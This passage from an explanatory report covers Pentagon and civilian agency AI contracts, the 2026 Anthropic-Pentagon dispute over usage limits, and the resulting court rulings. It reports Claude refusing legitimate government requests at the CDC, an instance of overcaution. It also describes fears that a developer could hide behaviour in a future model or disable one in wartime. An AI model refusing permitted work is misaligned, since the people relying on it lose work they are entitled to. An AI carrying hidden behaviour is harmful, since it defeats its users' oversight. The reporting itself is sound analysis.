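An agreement that both sides can revise also suits the technology. A ministry can specify a truck's payload before ordering it, but an agency that wants an AI assistant for intelligence analysts may not know what is possible until it has tried one, and the developer's next model may change what is possible. Bowne found that AI firms like flexible contracts and recommended that Congress let the Pentagon use other transactions more widely.

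The omitted rules protect the government, however. Without cost data, the Pentagon has less evidence that a price is fair, and auditors have less to examine later. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to challenge an award. The Pentagon can negotiate for some of these protections in each agreement, but it has to ask for them and have enough bargaining power to get them.

If the Pentagon held a competition for a prototype and the project succeeds, it may give the same company a follow-on production contract without another competition. A developer may therefore accept a small payment for the prototype for the chance of a much larger order later. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders.

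### $200 million or $2 million

The $200 million attached to each agreement is a ceiling on what the Pentagon may spend. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists obligations, meaning money legally committed, of $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, or 1% of the ceiling. xAI presumably contracted through AIQ Phase, since the CDAO named xAI as a winner on the same day. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI had won its agreement a month earlier, also with just under $2 million obligated.

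| Agreement | Ceiling | Latest public figure for money obligated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| Google, July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (July 2025) |
| xAI, July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (July 2025) |

By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by $1. It had also expanded the work in February, so the database may be missing later payments, or the Pentagon may be paying for the extra work under another contract. Publicly recorded amounts total about $8 million, out of combined ceilings of $800 million.

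A less prominent award can involve more money. US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated all $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov. Other large sums don't belong to any one developer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes a $100 million prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI was to supply a team led by another company with models that turn spoken commands into digital instructions, while xAI entered separately.

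### What the released papers contain

All four developers agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may give them benchmark datasets, which are collections of tasks for measuring a model's performance. Public benchmarks are poor measures of whether a model can sort intercepted messages or track a ship's spare parts. A developer can use the Pentagon's tests to find weaknesses that its commercial customers would not report, and to check whether a new version has fixed them.

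The Pentagon may also brief developers on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. The stated purpose is to "inform development / release of technologies", so a briefing might influence how a developer builds a model and when it releases it. The released pages do not show that this has happened.

In return, the developers describe how their models perform, forecast where the technology is going and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through their response to a simulated crisis. They also help officials imagine new threats and predict the risks of upcoming models.

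Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had focused on dangers that it suits them to emphasise, such as an AI arms race.

Her objection applies more strongly to advice on strategy than to advice about unreleased models. A developer knows things about its unreleased models that nobody else does, so the Pentagon should ask, and it can check the answers by testing the models when they arrive. Advice on strategy is harder to check, and a company that sells AI is unlikely to recommend buying less of it. Having four rival developers doesn't solve this, because they all benefit if the Pentagon buys more AI.

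The government blacked out descriptions of products and services added after July 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight" in an amendment dated 27 February 2026 that extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

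The visible part of the February amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations, to help staff install and use the company's system. This should help OpenAI learn what users need. It could also make the company harder to replace, because its engineers would know how the whole setup works.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on contract text calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI signed a version with the same contract number on 6 February, but says the released text was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was final, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers is labelled a draft.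 The text is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

### The agreements of May 2026

Even less is public about the Pentagon's next round of deals, with eight suppliers to its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all eight had signed formal agreements, but a Pentagon official said some did not yet have formal contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon would not disclose how much it was paying. A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal covered its Nemotron models, which are used to build agents, but not its chips.

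Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details about its eight agreements with AI companies. Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight and asked whether the terms were identical and how officials had chosen the companies. She singled out Reflection, which had not yet released a model, and asked whether any official had discussed its award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives.

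Her question about Trump Jr. is not evidence that he was involved, and there may be ordinary reasons to sign up a company early. Reflection is building open models, which the Pentagon could inspect and modify. Its spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding" and a "first step", which suggests a much weaker commitment than "contract" does. But if Congress cannot see the terms or the selection criteria, it cannot judge the choice.

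### Frontier models for a dollar

The same developers offered civilian agencies very low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced a $1 offer for Claude (GSA, 2025), and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per organisation (GSA, 2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini.

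These prices cannot have covered the cost of the chips and electricity, but the developers accepted the loss to win customers. GSA's Laura Stanton said that agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition" (GSA). During a trial, staff build their routines around one product, so by the time the price rises, switching would disrupt their work. Once one developer had offered a nearly free trial, its rivals risked losing those users unless they did the same.

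OpenAI says its agreements have given more than one million government employees access to ChatGPT. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing", an outcome developers would probably want.

The developers have since started charging for use. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The discount lasts until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Anthropic announced a 40% discount on 27 October, four days before its $1 offer was due to end. Neither company requires a minimum purchase, and both discounts are also open to state and local governments.

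A discount with no minimum purchase is much more conventional than charging $1, because Anthropic gets paid whenever an agency uses Claude. As long as 60% of the normal price covers the cost of running the model, Anthropic makes money on any use that would not otherwise have happened. It also avoids asking cautious officials to commit to a large sum in advance.

Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the government $1 billion. If that reflects a 40% discount, agencies would get $2.5 billion worth of Claude for $1.5 billion, which is nearly twice the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon agreements. The estimate is not a sales forecast, and reports of it give no time period.

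An agency can get a discount on the normal price and still pay much more than it did before. Suppose an office had 1,000 people using Claude at $1 each. If each person now uses $240 worth of tokens a year at the normal price, a 40% discount lowers the bill from $240,000 to $144,000. The office saves $96,000 against the normal price but pays 144 times what it paid before. The analyst firm Forrester warns that a few heavy users can account for much of such a bill, which makes budgeting difficult.

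The Department of Health and Human Services plans to buy Claude models without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The department may have good technical reasons, but such a purchase would also be a very good outcome for a developer that had provided almost free access for a year.

### What developers gain and risk

Government work can help a developer sell to other cautious customers. A hospital or bank cannot easily inspect a developer's security, but it may trust a product that officials have approved for sensitive data. Defence work also gives a developer some influence over the Pentagon's requirements, which other buyers may later adopt. The four companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy under their agreements.

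Government work also gives developers difficult problems to test their models on. They may benefit more from learning where a model fails than from secret data, which the Pentagon has good reason to keep out of commercial models. Threat briefings may also help developers defend themselves. Foreign intelligence services have an interest in stealing model weights, and the US government knows more about those services than any company does.

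Some executives and staff also want to support the armed forces. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it wanted the people defending the country to have "the best tools".

Classified work is a particular problem for staff who object, because they may never learn how the military uses what they built. Hundreds of Google employees made this point to their chief executive in April 2026. Chief executives may not know either. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had been used in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

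Developers can limit damage to their image by choosing what to emphasise. When OpenAI announced its 2025 agreement, it gave examples such as better access to health care for military families and cyber defence, whereas the Pentagon's notice mentioned warfighting first. OpenAI still faced a backlash when it signed its classified deal in February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had been "definitely rushed".

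Foreign customers may worry that a developer with close ties to the US government would put American needs first in a crisis. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 gave them reason to, although it resulted from export controls rather than a defence contract. There is little public evidence that any developer has lost foreign sales because of military work itself.

The political risk is much better documented. The administration declared Anthropic a security risk after the two sides disagreed over contract terms, and Hegseth later called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" in testimony to Congress. But Anthropic says weekly use of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since February 2026, when President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Business Today (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures.

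Developers on good terms with the administration still have to meet its political requirements. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing Trump's order that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which relied on DefenseScoop's reporting. The templates follow White House rules that let an agency end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Those rules do not bind national security systems, although agencies may apply them there. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and a later president could define it differently.

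### Lock-in and buying from several developers

Commercial customers and investors have paid for most of the development of frontier models, so these arrangements let government agencies use models that would cost them far too much to build themselves. Agencies also get help from the developers' engineers and early warning of what upcoming models may do.

An agency can become dependent on one model without deciding to. Analysts learn how it behaves, programmers write agents for it, and security staff approve a particular installation. Each step is sensible, but together they mean that changing models requires retraining staff, running new tests and perhaps getting new approvals. This vendor lock-in lets a supplier raise prices or insist on terms because the agency cannot easily leave.

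The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how difficult it can be for a government to leave an AI developer. The break began in late February 2026, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish moving its classified work to other models until the end of September, Vincent reported. Seven months is fast for military procurement but very slow during a war. The Pentagon has not disclosed the cost of the move.

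The Pentagon tries to avoid depending on one AI developer by buying from several. Its May 2026 agreements were part of an effort to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to the press release quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026). To switch models, the Pentagon needs the replacement to be on the right network already, with its own approval and access to the same data, and the software built around the models must work with more than one of them.

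Using several models costs the Pentagon more than using one, because it has to install, test and secure each of them. It also needs to know which model is best for each job, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon compares them. An agency that has four models but no good tests of its own may keep using the one its staff already know.

Having more suppliers can protect the Pentagon well if their problems are unrelated. If each of three developers had an independent 2% chance of withdrawing its model in a given year, all three would withdraw in the same year only about once in 125,000 years. But one chip shortage could affect all three, or they could all object to the same military operation. The Pentagon also has fewer than eight alternatives among its eight suppliers, since Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there mainly to run other companies' models.

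Using several models does not reduce dependence on an integrator. The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven but kept Palantir's software, where the users, data connections and procedures are. Replacing Palantir could be harder than replacing any of the models, and switching to open-weight models would not change that.

Buying from several developers also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power. Officials reportedly hoped that the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept their terms, and Warren objected to using other suppliers to pressure the company. Any large customer would use suppliers this way, but here one term at issue was whether a developer may limit how the military uses its model.

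## Who controls a model that a state depends on

Limiting how customers use a model is one way a developer can control it. The developer may also be able to switch the model off, replace it with a new version, or decide during training which requests it will refuse. Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over all four kinds of control in 2026, and the Pentagon feared some powers that Anthropic did not have.

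### Four kinds of control

The developer controls permitted uses through a contract, in which the customer promises to follow the developer's usage policy. If the customer breaks that promise, the model may still carry out requests that violate the policy.

Whoever runs the computers can switch a model off. A developer can quickly block an online customer's account, but it can't disable a copy on a network it has no connection to. Control over updates is much the same, since a classified network gets a new version only when somebody installs it.

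Control over training is the hardest to hand over, because the developer trains the model before delivering it. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any network. The customer can test for refusals by trying many requests, but nobody can reliably find them by inspecting billions of weights.

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon revealed how control of Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for national security agencies, is divided. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin listed facts that the government had not disputed. Once the Pentagon has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To make changes, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

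| Kind of control | Ordinary online Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anthropic sets the policy and can watch for violations | Anthropic sets limits by contract but cannot see violations |
| Switching off | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its suppliers |
| Changes | Anthropic | Anthropic trains a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic | Anthropic, though the Pentagon can test the result |

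### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Anthropic's limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage policy for Pentagon work was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of such warfare, in which Claude identifies a military target, decides that the target meets the criteria for an attack and launches the strike.

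In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

An "all lawful purposes" clause removes the developer's own limits on use and leaves only those set by law. Before an operation, government lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and a court may never review their decision if the operation is secret.

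Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for what AI could do in surveillance. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably not want to do that during a battle. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

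### February and March 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

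Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

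The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
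| Result | Ruling for Anthropic, 27 August | Ruling for the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

The Pentagon gave its written reasons in the California case in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, a day after the designations, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

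Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The government could therefore keep Claude out of Pentagon work whatever Lin decided.

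### The California ruling

Lin's August judgment depended partly on what Anthropic could do. By then the government had stopped defending Michael's claim that the company could interfere with a model in use. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument.

The government argued that models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is a real possibility, because tests can miss behaviour that only a rare request triggers. But OpenAI's and Google's models carry the same risk, so the Pentagon needed a reason to fear Anthropic in particular.

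Lin found that the government made the decision because of Anthropic's public criticism. Michael had repeatedly mentioned the criticism, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment and had punished Anthropic without first giving it a hearing. She also ruled that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252 and that the decision was arbitrary.

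Lin thought the government's other actions were inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Michael had kept negotiating, and officials had since discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could also cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from contractors' private business.

The government did win on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

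### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude under § 4713 by training it to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that a list containing "sabotage" and malicious functions should cover only malicious acts. But the majority did not think "manipulate" always implied a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On that reading, the company's reasons for restricting Claude did not matter.

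The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused government requests more than once, and also mentioned a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

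Lin had treated similar incidents as minor. The refusals that the government cited to her occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

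The incidents give some reason to think that a model may refuse a legitimate request when a user needs an answer, but neither is good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon. A missile-defence crew, unlike a disease researcher, cannot wait for the developer to fix such a refusal. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing Claude on military requests before installing it, and Lin found that it already did so.

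Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote § 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts could reach different results on the supply-chain laws because the laws are worded differently. Their conclusions on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures against it. The D.C. majority found no causal connection, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

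Each court had some evidence on its side. It supports the D.C. majority that Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation to a contract term, and that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any such threat. But Michael gave the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for distrusting it, and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went far beyond replacing a supplier. The Pentagon may have dropped Anthropic for refusing the term and punished it so severely because of the publicity.

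### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling on the supply chain label. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover potentially any contractor, excused the lack of a hearing beforehand and ignored evidence of retaliation.

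A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

That position is hard to defend if a supplier can "manipulate" a product simply by designing it to do some things and not others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a government that had not paid its bills. A court might well say no, but the company would have less protection under the majority's reading than under a rule requiring malice.

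Full courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still thought a rehearing likely, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, contractors may still have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

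### The case for the government

The government's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force.
2. A supplier that adds limits of its own takes part of that decision away from them.
3. In war, a tool that refuses or changes at the wrong moment can cost lives.
4. Officials cannot fully inspect a model, so they have to trust its maker.

If all four are true, the Pentagon should not depend on a developer that has already said which lawful orders its product should not carry out.

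Amodei accepted the first step, saying publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He denied the second, since refusing to sell a product for some purpose leaves the buyer free to get it elsewhere. Hegseth had told him that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. But that freedom is worth less once a military has built its systems around one model, as the Pentagon had with Claude on its classified networks.

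The third step applies differently to each kind of control. Anthropic could not have switched off a copy of Claude on a classified network, so that fear was mistaken. But the model could have refused a request because Anthropic had trained it to, and a legal dispute could have arisen over a use that the contract prohibited.

Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, emphasised the uncertainty itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to what happens when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer planning an operation has to know whether the software will work, and even a vague limit that the developer never enforces can make that officer hesitate.

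The Pentagon also needs to trust a model's maker, but that applies to every developer, not just Anthropic. Michael's idea of using several models would protect the Pentagon better than excluding one developer, if it can switch between them quickly. Together, the four steps give the Pentagon a good reason to find another supplier for its weapons and targeting systems, but they don't explain why a housing agency should stop using Claude.

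### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument also begins with the law, but with its gaps:

1. AI makes some harmful things possible before lawmakers have dealt with them.
2. The maker of a model knows where it is unreliable.
3. A company may therefore decline to sell it for certain uses, and say why.
4. A government that punishes the company for doing so is retaliating against it.

Surveillance is the best example of a gap in the law, because the old rules relied partly on how much work it used to take. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy phone location records and read public social media posts. When people had to do the reading, the agency could study only a few suspects closely. With a model, it might use the same lawful sources to build a profile of almost everyone.

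One reply is that Congress should fill such gaps, since voters did not elect Amodei. Different companies would also set different limits, and a company can change its own at any time. Anthropic has called for regulation of frontier developers. Until Congress acts, an "all lawful purposes" clause leaves the decision to the agency that wants to use the model.

The argument about reliability is more convincing for weapons. Anthropic tests Claude extensively and may know of failures that a customer has not found, but it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and the Pentagon knows far more about weapons. A joint test might therefore settle the question better than either side's assertion. If unreliability is the only reason for the limit on weapons use, the limit should be temporary. That reasoning does not apply to mass surveillance, which a more reliable model could make worse.

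Most people accept that a company may turn down a contract. Amodei distinguished between "high-level usage areas" and operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. If Michael described the offer of real-time exceptions accurately, the offer blurred that distinction, because the company would have had to decide on particular operations.

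The courts disagreed about Anthropic's claim of retaliation. A supplier that rejects an essential term can expect to lose the contract, so not every bad consequence of a refusal is a punishment. Anthropic's case depends on how far the government went beyond ending the contract.

### OpenAI's limits

Hegseth objected to Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain similar ones. The principles OpenAI published on 8 July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", Broadband Breakfast reported. Anthropic had not insisted on the third limit in the final negotiations, so OpenAI's written list is longer.

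The wording is ambiguous. A model that ranks targets for a person to approve might not be "directing" a weapon. If a contract defines mass domestic surveillance as surveillance that is already illegal, the ban adds nothing to an "all lawful purposes" clause. If the ban also covers legal surveillance, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit it refused from Anthropic.

The public can't tell which is the case. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section when it released OpenAI's amended contract. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His opinion is not independent, because OpenAI is a rival that had just signed a deal with the Pentagon.

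Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts could differ more in enforcement than in wording. Anthropic had a contractual promise but could not see whether the Pentagon kept it. OpenAI's contract lets it place engineers with military units, where they may learn how people use its models, though classification rules could stop them from telling anyone. OpenAI could also train its models to refuse prohibited requests. But the Pentagon wanted models with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract text that OpenAI says it rejected, and the D.C. majority has since treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation.

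OpenAI also describes its role more modestly than Anthropic does. It says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", whereas Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would betray its founding purpose. This difference in attitude may have mattered as much to Hegseth as any difference in the terms.

### NSPM-11's rule on vendor control

In June 2026, three months after the designations, Trump made the Pentagon's concern a general rule in NSPM-11. Agencies must use contracts and other means to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A vendor can still make changes with the government's prior approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump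 orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a company cannot satisfy it just by promising not to act. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut an agency off even if it has promised not to. To remove that ability, the agency needs a copy of the weights on computers the developer cannot reach, and the right to keep using it after a dispute.

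Even then, the agency may depend on a cloud company that runs the computers. Microsoft, for example, cut off services to an Israeli defence ministry unit. Adversaries can also disable a data centre by force. The Next Web reports that Iranian drone strikes in 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The rule clearly covers two of the four kinds of control: switching a model off and changing it. Lin found that Anthropic already could not do either to Claude models on Pentagon systems. It is less certain whether the rule covers training. A model that refuses a lawful request in a sense prevents its own use, but every developer trains its models to refuse some things. If the rule literally banned trained refusals, agencies would have almost no frontier models to buy.

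Trump dealt with companies' limits on use through a separate order to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. Crowell & Moring expects the order to apply to companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. Agencies may end such contracts "for default", which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which does not require the supplier to have done anything wrong.

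### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth raised it on 24 February as a way to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. There is no public sign that the government has used the Act against the company.

Trump made a vaguer threat three days later. He warned that if Anthropic was not helpful while agencies phased out its products, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

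It's not clear that the Act would have worked. The government can make a truck factory deliver the army's trucks first, but Hegseth wanted Anthropic to sell on terms it offered nobody. Commerce Department rules generally let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

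The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, so an order that overrode the contractual limits would have needed little from Anthropic's engineers. But an order to train a new model with fewer refusals would have needed months of their cooperation. The Pentagon would then have been relying on a model made by people working against their will, which would have done little to resolve distrust.

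A state may fear a supplier because it cannot do without the product, so a company could be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin thought a company could not easily be both, and that the threat therefore contradicted the designation. It is harder to explain why Hegseth would call Claude essential on Tuesday and ban it on Friday. He may have been making whatever threats he thought would get Anthropic to sign.

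### The cost of leaving Claude

The Pentagon has not published what it spent moving its classified work to other models. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved by 10 September, so the Pentagon missed its deadline.

The full cost would include new licences, security tests, rewritten software and the time users spent learning how another model behaves, minus any savings from the replacements. If Maven's users prefer the new models, as Michael claims, some of the spending may have bought an improvement the Pentagon would have wanted anyway.

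Other organisations also faced disruption. Industry associations told Lin that their members had to re-engineer products for the government and did not know which rules applied to work that Claude had helped produce. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

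Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had an obvious interest in giving a high figure, and nobody has been able to test it because Lin's injunction suspended many of the measures within a month.

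## Whether state demand speeds up AI development

Anthropic released its most capable models yet in April and June 2026, within four months after the Pentagon decided to drop it as a supplier. A developer can evidently keep advancing without the Pentagon's business, at least for a while. It is harder to say how much governments speed up AI in general, because nobody can observe how fast it would advance without them.

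The useful comparison is with a world where companies have the same investors and customers, but no government buys, funds or promotes frontier AI for national security. That world still includes older public research, because governments have already spent that money, although there might be no frontier models at all without ARPANET and decades of academic grants.

### Purchases

The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with frontier AI developers have ceilings of $200 million each, but its publicly known commitments under them total only about $8 million. Even if it spent the full $800 million in two years, the four companies would share $400 million a year. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue alone was near $70 billion.

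Investment is a better guide to the pace of development because it pays for the chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Growth of 77% a year is about 0.16% a day, so an extra $400 million, or 0.055% of $725 billion, would bring the four companies to any given level of spending about eight hours sooner.

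This rough calculation assumes that progress follows spending. Much of the $725 billion pays for serving existing customers. If only a tenth of it advanced the frontier, and all of the Pentagon's money did, the gain would be three or four days.

Later or secret contracts could be larger, and the Pentagon has not published the value of its May 2026 agreements with eight suppliers. But a contract would have to be worth about $35 billion a year to bring progress forward by a month, or about $3.5 billion if only a tenth of private investment counts. The largest relevant public figure is the spy agencies' $9 billion request for computing equipment, which is for running models rather than training them. When chips are scarce, such an order may leave fewer for developers.

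Government purchases matter more to small developers than to large ones. A French defence contract is a bigger share of Mistral's business than a Pentagon contract is of Google's, and a start-up such as Reflection can show its Pentagon deal to investors. But neither Mistral nor Reflection sets the pace of frontier development, and the Chinese military's published AI contracts are too small to change that pace much.

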